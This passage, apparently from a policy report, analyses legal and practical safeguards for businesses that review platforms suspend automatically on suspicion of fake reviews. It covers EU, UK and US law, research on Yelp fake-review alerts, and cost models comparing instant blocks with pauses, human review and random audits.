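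Under Article 22's exceptions, a platform may let software decide if this is necessary for its contract with the business owner, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the owner explicitly consents. When the platform relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the owner obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The meaning of "necessary" is therefore crucial. A platform could convincingly argue that it can't fulfil its contracts without automated fraud detection, but suspending an established business is a separate decision. If four employees could review all 13,950 flagged businesses in a year, as calculated earlier, it is hard to see why software has to make that decision alone.

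The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for a platform to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each suspension. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

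The photographer could argue that her fraud score is like the woman's credit score. If the employee sees only the number 97 and a "confirm" button, the employee draws on the score as strongly as any lender could. The comparison isn't exact, because the Court was partly concerned that splitting a decision between two companies would leave a gap in protection, whereas a platform usually calculates the score and imposes the suspension itself.

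### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

A Dutch case about Uber drivers is closer to hers. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged this in court. Uber said that its employees had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of the drivers. It ruled that Uber hadn't heard the drivers' side and hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a news article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute.

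The platform therefore has to prove that its human review was real. That matters because the photographer can't see who opened her file or what they looked at. The court's reasons also match what a review needs in practice to be useful.

In related cases, drivers used the GDPR's right of access to seek information from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Six Uber drivers wanted to know how its systems affected matching, prices and ratings. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions. The photographer could make a similar request to find out why the software suspected her. She probably wouldn't receive everything, because much of the evidence would be data about the reviewers, and details of the detection methods would help cheats.

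### What the Omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal would weaken her argument about necessity. At present, the fact that a person could decide equally well can count against a platform's claim that it needed software to decide alone. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. The trade-union study applies this change to the Uber case and concludes that it would have strengthened Uber's position.

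The Council of the EU has revised this part more than once. EDRi, a digital-rights network, welcomed an early compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble still stated that a company may use software alone even if a human could make the decision. If that survived into law, the photographer would still have the right in name, but she would lose one of her best arguments for using it.

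It is unclear whether the October position keeps the May wording. The Society for Computers & Law's summary lists several changes to the GDPR and doesn't mention Article 22, but a summary can leave out a sentence of this kind. Parliament could also reject the wording.

The proposal could also make evidence harder to obtain. According to the trade-union study, companies might refuse requests for personal data by arguing that the person was using data protection rights for another purpose, such as preparing an employment claim. The Council's May draft focused on abusive intent, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. An owner who asks why she lost her page has no such intent, so the Council's version looks much safer for her.

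### A courier gets more protection than a photographer

The EU's Platform Work Directive has a simpler rule. Article 10(5) requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a person performing platform work "shall be taken by a human being". The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also get human review of significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A human must therefore decide whether to suspend a courier's account, and the courier can have a human review that decision.

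Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, while eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania had joined them by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a survey by EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive.

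The Commission can take late governments to court. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Germany, which had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a whistleblower directive. Meanwhile, workers in most of the EU can't fully rely on the new rule, because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national law implements it. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the trade-union institute, who found the delays neither surprising nor dramatic. She was more worried that some governments, particularly the Czech one, might use the directive to reduce existing protection.

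The table shows how uneven the result is.

| Whose account the platform suspends | Does EU law require a human decision first? |
|---|---|
| A restaurant chain run by a company | No |
| The photographer, as a sole trader | Yes if the effect is significant, unless an exception in Article 22 applies |
| A cleaner who works through an app in Italy | Yes |
| The same cleaner in Germany | Only under Article 22, until Germany adopts the new rule |

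The usual justification is that workers are more dependent on the platform. An app may choose a courier's jobs, set the pay and measure every delivery, and the courier can't take customers to another app. The photographer sets her own prices, keeps her clients' phone numbers and can advertise elsewhere.

This explains why the directive treats many workers as employees, but it doesn't fully explain the rule on suspensions, which protects everyone who performs platform work, including the genuinely self-employed. Human Rights Watch cites a Commission estimate that only about one in five platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed. A self-employed cleaner who gets jobs through a cleaning app will have a right to a human decision. One who gets the same jobs from a profile on an online map will have to argue about exceptions to Article 22, even though that cleaner may depend just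 as much on one company.

The difference in evidence is another reason to give businesses accused of fake reviews more protection than couriers accused of fraud. A delivery app has records of each order, route and payment, so it can often see whether the courier took part in a fraud. A review platform rarely sees who paid for the photographer's reviews. Human review is therefore likely to correct more mistakes in her case than in the courier's, provided the person doing it asks her for information the platform doesn't have.

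A better reason for not extending the directive's rule to every business account is that checking the millions of fake profiles platforms remove would protect very few honest owners, and large companies need less help. Neither point applies to an established sole trader who gets most of her customers through one dominant platform, so it is hard to justify giving her less protection than the courier.

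The EU's AI Act also distinguishes workers from business owners. Its rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have delayed until December 2027, cover some software used to manage workers. Software that suspends a business's review profile doesn't count as high-risk just because the owner depends on the profile for her living.

### Laws that push platforms to act

Other rules penalise platforms for leaving fake reviews online. EU law on unfair commercial practices bans posting or commissioning fake reviews. It also bans traders from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable and proportionate steps to check.

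Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned writing or commissioning reviews that are fake or conceal a reward. A company that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, can decide without going to court that a company has broken the ban, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

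The Act doesn't require platforms to block the reviewed businesses, and a platform could comply by removing the fake reviews. Google and Amazon went further in their undertakings to the CMA, where they committed to sanction businesses as well. Google's escalating restrictions and Amazon's seller bans therefore partly fulfil promises to a regulator. Under its undertakings, Google can delay a first sanction, so it doesn't have to act instantly on first suspicion.

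A platform that faces fines for inaction but few consequences for wrongful blocks has an incentive to block too readily. Under the earlier rule, a thirty-day block required a 75% probability of guilt, because blocking an innocent business cost its owner 9,000. Suppose a wrongful block costs the platform only 500 in lost advertising and staff time, while letting a cheat continue costs it an expected 3,000 in fines and lost trust. The platform would then benefit from blocking whenever the probability of guilt was above about 14%.

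EU law gives platforms some reason to avoid suspending businesses wrongly. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 4% for breaches of people's rights under the GDPR. But regulators can more easily notice a platform full of fake reviews than a few thousand suspended photographers. DSA fines also punish bad procedures, so they protect an innocent owner only if a better procedure would have cleared her.

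The photographer would have less protection in Britain, where the DSA doesn't apply. The UK kept its own version of the P2B Regulation after leaving the EU, so she could still expect notice before a termination. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that allow software alone to make most decisions, as long as the person affected can make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated under these rules if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which should prevent a platform from avoiding the safeguards by having an employee click a button.

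### A blocked business in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. The rule bans businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The FTC can ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

To penalise a business for buying fake reviews, the FTC has to show that the business knew or should have known they were false. It can't penalise a restaurant merely because fake praise appeared on its page. A platform's software can impose a damaging block with much weaker evidence that the restaurant was responsible. The FTC's rule doesn't require platforms to do this, because it exempts companies that merely host consumers' reviews, so American platforms face less legal pressure to block businesses than British ones.

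In the United States, platforms face few legal obstacles to blocking businesses without human review. The constitutional right to a hearing binds governments, not private companies, and no general federal law entitles a blocked business to a statement of reasons, a human decision or an appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. Courts have used it to dismiss many claims by users whose posts or accounts a platform removed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which posts to display.

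In *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), several small businesses claimed that Yelp had manipulated their reviews to make them buy advertising. A federal appeals court held that they had no existing right to have positive reviews appear on Yelp, so withholding those reviews to sell advertising wouldn't amount to extortion. The court didn't find that Yelp had done this. A business owner would therefore have trouble claiming a right to genuine reviews that an automated system removed.

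Contract law gives owners a better chance if the platform promised something specific. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the same court held that Section 230 did not bar users' claim that Meta had broken its promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. An owner might similarly sue a platform that promised a human appeal but let software decide it. But most platforms' terms give them wide discretion to suspend accounts, and many require businesses to use private arbitration.

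If a platform falsely tells customers that a restaurant bought reviews, the owner could also try to sue for defamation. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's statements, but a warning the platform writes is its own statement. Careful wording can reduce that risk. A banner that says only that the platform removed suspicious reviews may be true even if a rival posted them, although many diners will take it to mean that the restaurant cheated.

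## Options between instant blocking and review of every case

A platform that suspects the restaurant can act immediately without imposing the full penalty. It can hide the forty reviews, warn diners, pause reviewing for two days or ask the owner for an explanation. It can also have staff check the most damaging blocks before they take effect and a sample of the rest afterwards. Each option has its own weaknesses, which dishonest people will exploit.

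### Acting on the reviews alone

If the platform hides only the forty reviews, the restaurant keeps its page and its ten years of ratings. The platform doesn't have to work out who arranged the reviews, and a rival who bought them to get the restaurant punished fails. If the reviews were genuine, the owner loses them but can still get new customers.

Hiding fake reviews barely deters anyone from buying them. One store on Dianping paid about $6 a review. At that price, forty reviews would cost $240. If the platform's filter catches three out of four, an owner who wants forty to stay up must buy 160, for $960. That may still be cheaper than advertising, and the owner risks nothing by trying again next month.

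### Warning the public

A warning on the restaurant's page adds a deterrent, but it may do as much damage as a block. The best evidence on this comes from Yelp, an American review site that has posted fake-review alerts since 2012. Each alert lasts 90 days.

*How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, by Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, covers about 750,000 reviews of the 4,963 businesses that received an alert from Yelp between 2012 and 2023. Of these, 1,749 got an alert saying that Yelp had caught someone offering payment or other rewards for reviews. The other 3,214 got a vaguer alert about suspicious activity, such as many positive reviews from one internet address. It warned that someone "may be trying to artificially inflate the rating", without saying who.

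The researchers used an event study, which lines up businesses by the date of their alert instead of by calendar date. They compared these businesses' ratings each quarter with those of about 150,000 others, adjusting for lasting differences between businesses. The alerted businesses' ratings began to pull ahead almost four years before the alert. Their lead peaked at 0.32 stars two quarters before the alert, disappeared in the quarter it was issued, and didn't return over the next three years.

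The ratings only fell back to normal, though Watson and colleagues call this a ratings penalty. The businesses lost an advantage that an honest business wouldn't have had, so we can't use the fall to estimate how much a wrongful alert would harm an honest one. The cause of the fall is also uncertain. Owners may have stopped buying reviews, or customers who saw the alert may have given harsher ratings. Yelp didn't choose businesses at random, and nobody outside the company knows its criteria. If it tended to pick businesses whose ratings had just jumped, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The data also leave out people who saw an alert and ate elsewhere, because they left no review.

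An experiment measured some of that reaction by showing 303 people a café's page, with about half seeing the payment alert first. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to choose or recommend the café was 4.84 without the alert and 4.26 with it. The share who read any of the café's reviews was 78% without the alert and 65% with it. However, people who saw the alert had a better opinion of Yelp, at 5.17 compared with 4.48.

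In a follow-up with 301 people, willingness to choose the café was 4.84 without an alert, 4.48 with the vague alert and 4.30 with the payment alert. The vague alert reduced willingness about two-thirds as much as the payment alert did, and the difference between the two was small enough to be chance. Careful wording may protect a platform from a defamation claim, but it seems to do little to protect an innocent owner from customers' suspicion.

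A false alert would presumably have improved participants' opinion of Yelp just as much, because they had no way to check whether the café had cheated. Watson and colleagues also followed about 27,000 Yelp users who had reviewed a business while its alert was showing. These users' later reviews of other businesses were only about one word longer, at around 140 words, but received roughly a third more "useful" votes than expected without the alert, according to the researchers' model. The researchers conclude that more platforms should publish alerts instead of silently deleting fake reviews. Their results support this for businesses that cheated, but the researchers didn't study businesses that Yelp had wrongly accused.

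A wrongful warning can cost a business more than a short wrongful block. The photographer in the earlier examples loses 2,240 if her page disappears for a month. Suppose a warning instead turns away one in eight of the customers who can reach her only through the page. She loses 280 a month, or 840 over 90 days, about as much as from an eleven-day block. Unlike a missing page, the warning may also lead couples to tell their friends that she cheats.

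A platform should therefore need about as much evidence for a 90-day warning as for a suspension that does similar damage. It could also explain the situation without accusing the business, as Google does when it freezes reviews after a spam attack. Yelp has newer alerts for when a business's actions prompt the public to post reviews that are probably fake. A notice that a restaurant had just been on television could work similarly. Watson and colleagues think such alerts may affect customers quite differently, but haven't tested them.

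### A pause that ends by itself

A holding pause gives an employee time to examine the case. The platform might hide the forty reviews and accept no new ones for two days. If an employee confirms that the restaurant arranged the reviews, the platform imposes a thirty-day block; otherwise, the pause ends.

Ending pauses automatically matters most when the platform is short of staff. If a pause lasts until an employee lifts it, innocent owners stay restricted until the platform reaches their cases. If it expires automatically, the platform has to release some cheats before deciding their cases, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers. Suppose pauses last two days, a team can decide 100 cases a day, and a software update flags 1,000 businesses at once. The team decides 200 cases before the other 800 pauses end. Some of those 800 businesses are guilty, but the platform can keep their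 suspect reviews hidden while it catches up.

We can estimate when pausing and reviewing is better than imposing a thirty-day block immediately. As before, a thirty-day block costs an honest business 9,000. Suppose a two-day pause costs it 200 if the reviewer spots the mistake, which happens 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, the full block follows and the business loses 9,000. The average cost to an honest business is then

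$$0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 9{,}000 = 3{,}720$$

The pause saves an honest business 9,000 − 3,720 = 5,280 on average. The platform must also pay 20 for each review, whether or not the business is honest. If the probability of guilt is $p$, the two policies cost the same when

$$(1-p) \times 5{,}280 = 20$$

This gives $1-p = 0.38\%$, so pausing and reviewing is cheaper until the platform is about 99.6% sure of guilt, which means that about one in 264 of the businesses is innocent.

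But reviewers also clear some guilty businesses. Suppose they clear 5% of them, and each does 3,000 of harm that the block would have prevented. This adds an average of 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 for each guilty business, so the two policies now cost the same when

$$(1-p) \times 5{,}280 = 20 + 150p$$

Rearranging gives $5{,}260 = 5{,}430p$, so the point falls to about 96.9%, or one innocent business in 32. The table shows how this point changes with reviewer quality.

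| Innocent businesses cleared | Guilty businesses cleared | Pausing and reviewing is cheaper until guilt is |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 99.6% likely |
| 60% | 5% | 96.9% likely |
| 60% | 20% | 89.5% likely |
| 30% | 5% | 93.9% likely |
| 10% | 5% | 83.5% likely |
| 5% | 5% | 71.2% likely |

The reviewers in the last row clear cases at random. They help only when the probability of guilt is below 71.2%, but the earlier rule requires at least 75% for a thirty-day block. They therefore never improve on a platform that already follows that rule.

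A platform that has never measured its reviewers' accuracy doesn't know which row applies to it. Suppose it is 90% sure that a business is guilty. Reviewers who clear 60% of innocent businesses and 5% of guilty ones would save an average of 373 per case, while reviewers who clear only 10% of the innocent would lose an average of 67. Without measurements, the platform can't claim either that its reviewers protect owners or that review is a waste of money. Until it has them, review is the safer choice at that level of confidence, because skipping good review costs much more than paying for poor review.

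The platform also has to know how likely a business is to be guilty. A fraud score of 97 means a 97% probability of guilt only if about 97 of every 100 businesses with that score are guilty.

### Giving the owner time to answer

The reviewers in this calculation fail to recognize 40% of innocent businesses as innocent. An owner's explanation could help them make fewer of these mistakes, so the platform should ask for one at the start of the pause, in a notice that specifies what needs explaining.

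In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) propose a notice of this kind for drivers, couriers and other gig workers in India. They interviewed 16 workers and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. Workers complained that platforms gave no reasons for some decisions and set no deadlines for resolving complaints. One driver said that his platform deactivates drivers when a customer complains about an accident, even if somebody else caused it. A restaurant blocked because a rival posted fake reviews is similarly penalized for what somebody else did.

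Kumar and Narayanan want to replace one-line messages about a "policy violation" with a "Deactivation Card". Their sample card shows the rule the worker allegedly broke, the evidence (a selfie that didn't match on a particular order at 14:22) and the length of the suspension (72 hours). The worker has 48 hours to appeal through a button on the card, by uploading a new selfie and an identity document and explaining what happened. The card then shows which employee has the case and when to expect a decision, normally within 24 to 72 hours. Penalties would progress from a warning to a temporary suspension and then to deactivation, with advice at each step on how to avoid the next one.

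The platform could send the restaurant owner a similar card, naming the weekend, showing her the forty reviews and asking what happened. She could then mention the television programme, which she might not think of if the notice said only "fake engagement". A cheat would learn little from seeing the reviews, because anyone would expect forty in a weekend to look suspicious. The platform would have more reason to conceal that twelve of the accounts shared a phone, because a cheat who knew this would use separate phones next time.

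The sample card's deadlines would not protect an innocent worker very well, because the suspension starts immediately. Even if the worker appeals within minutes, the decision may not come until the suspension ends. A worker who appeals just before the 48-hour deadline might wait until 120 hours after the notice, two days after the suspension is over. The restaurant would be better off with only a mild pause while the platform waited for an answer. A driver uses the app every day, but a restaurant owner who checks her profile once a week could easily miss a 48-hour deadline, so the platform shouldn't treat her silence as an admission.

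The card is an untested design proposal, so we don't know whether it would reduce mistakes. In addition to the notice, Kumar and Narayanan want a person involved in every decision to deactivate an account.

### Saving reviewers for the worst mistakes

A platform with few reviewers can reserve them for the measures that would do the most damage if applied by mistake. The table repeats the calculation for the three measures from the earlier cost example, assuming reviewers clear 60% of innocent businesses and 5% of guilty ones.

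| Measure | Cost to an innocent business | Harm prevented if guilty | Pausing and reviewing is cheaper until guilt is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day pause | 300 | 300 | 53% likely |
| Thirty-day block | 9,000 | 3,000 | 96.9% likely |
| Permanent removal | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99.0% likely |

Reviewing a three-day pause is rarely worthwhile, because a review that takes two days can spare an innocent business only one day of the pause. Permanent removal almost always deserves a review. Grab, the ride-hailing company, has an analyst review the case before any block.

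Large Chinese shopping sites sort refund disputes in a similar way. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who handle these disputes for merchants or platforms. Many disputes concern "refund-only" claims, in which a customer gets money back without returning the product. One platform employee said the company directly approves most claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) and accepts the loss. Expensive products and customers with suspicious histories get stricter checks, and people decide the cases that customers won't settle with the software. In one workflow for large claims, three colleagues discuss the evidence before deciding.

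Customers have learned to exploit automatic approval. Merchants and platform employees described AI-generated pictures of mouldy durians, cracked shoes and a plastic phone case snapped in half. One merchant found that someone had used one altered photo to claim compensation from four shops.

A platform should send a case to a person when the likely loss is large for that business, even if it is small for the platform. A fruit seller told the researchers that he makes about one yuan of profit on an order, so bearing a false claim for 20 yuan could wipe out his profit on twenty orders. Contesting the claim would cost him more in labour than he could recover. Review platforms could similarly underestimate the harm of a block if they judged its severity by its length. A three-day freeze on new reviews is trivial for a chain restaurant, but it could ruin the opening weekend of a café that has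 no reviews yet.

Merchants also said they could rarely get their money back once a platform had refunded a customer and closed the case, even if the returned product exposed the fraud. An automatic block is easier to undo because the platform can restore the page, so the platform should never delete the reviews or ratings before a person has decided the case.

Sending a case to a person doesn't guarantee careful review. One platform employee said they had so many cases that they had no time to analyse them, and another said employees lost bonuses for responding slowly. Zhang and colleagues drew on accounts from 29 people in one country and didn't measure how common any of the problems were.

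The researchers recommend using standard rules to reject claims from flagged accounts automatically and sending ambiguous cases to specialists. This wouldn't work well for blocks, because an innocent restaurant with a high fraud score would be blocked automatically, and the specialists would never see its case.

### Auditing automatic blocks at random

A platform might be sure enough about one kind of case to block without prior human review. For example, it may find dozens of reviewers' accounts on the phone a restaurant owner uses to manage the restaurant's profile. It can check whether such blocks are correct by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them.

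If a platform's reviewers clear 60% of innocent businesses and 5% of guilty ones, skipping review makes sense when fewer than about 3.1% of blocks are wrongful. The platform can be about 95% confident that its rate is below this limit if investigators check 95 random blocks and find no mistakes. If its reviewers never cleared a guilty business, the limit would be about 0.38%, and the platform would need roughly 790 checks without a mistake to be equally confident.

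Audits mostly help businesses that are flagged later, so they are a poor substitute for human review before a permanent removal. They suit short blocks better, where each mistake does less harm and there are enough cases to sample.

The platform can also use audits to measure its reviewers' accuracy, but this gets harder as the software improves, because fewer of the flagged businesses are innocent. Suppose it investigates 400 flagged businesses in depth and compares the results with its ordinary reviewers' decisions. If 35.5% are innocent, as in the earlier example, the sample contains 142 innocent businesses, which is enough to estimate the reviewers' 60% clearance rate for innocent businesses to within about eight percentage points. If only 3% are innocent, the sample contains just 12, and the estimate could be off by almost thirty points. The platform would then have to add planted cases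 with known answers.

### How cheats would use these rules

Dishonest owners will take advantage of any notice they get. In the cost example, a guilty business does 100 units of harm a day. If the platform gives fourteen days' notice and does nothing else, the business does 1,400 units of harm in that time, almost half of what a thirty-day block would prevent. Hiding the suspect reviews on the first day removes most of what the owner gains from the delay. The owner could still sell the profile or open a new one before the deadline, so the platform might also have to stop profile transfers during the notice period. The platform should set one deadline that doesn't restart whenever the owner sends a message.

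Chinese refund fraudsters exploit a similar gap. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that some customers post a product back after the platform has refunded them, then ask the delivery company to reroute the parcel to them so that they keep both the product and the money.

Dishonest owners could also invent an explanation and use AI to forge the evidence. Some employees in the Chinese study ask for extra photos or a video, which are harder to fake consistently, though perhaps not for long. The platform would do better to rely on records it can check elsewhere, such as the broadcaster's schedule.

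A guilty owner has almost nothing to lose by appealing, so many will appeal if it might get them unblocked. If all 13,950 blocked businesses in the earlier example appealed, instead of 1,440, the work would rise from 720 hours to 6,975, or about four full-time employees. A platform could afford that, but it would need about forty employees if each owner used software to send ten appeals. Charging for appeals would deter some cheats, but also a photographer who has just lost most of her income. It would be fairer to allow one free appeal for each block, and another only if the owner has new evidence.

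A sudden surge of cases threatens pauses more than appeals, because a pause lapses if nobody reviews it in time. Cheats could overwhelm staff by buying fake praise for hundreds of innocent businesses on the same weekend. They would gain little if the platform kept the suspect reviews of their own businesses hidden after the pauses ended. Separate teams for pauses and appeals would prevent the surge from also delaying appeals from owners who were already blocked.

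The platform itself could abuse pauses by renewing them. Fifteen consecutive two-day pauses amount to a thirty-day block that nobody has reviewed. Thirty days without a break costs an innocent business 9,000, compared with 3,000 for fifteen separate pauses at 200 each. To prevent this, the platform could limit automatic pauses to, say, four days in any ninety, and require a person to approve anything beyond that.

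The limit has to cover new suspicious reviews too. Otherwise, a rival could keep the restaurant paused indefinitely by buying it another batch of positive reviews every two days. After the four days, the software could still hide each new batch, but it couldn't restrict the restaurant again until a person had looked into who was buying the reviews.
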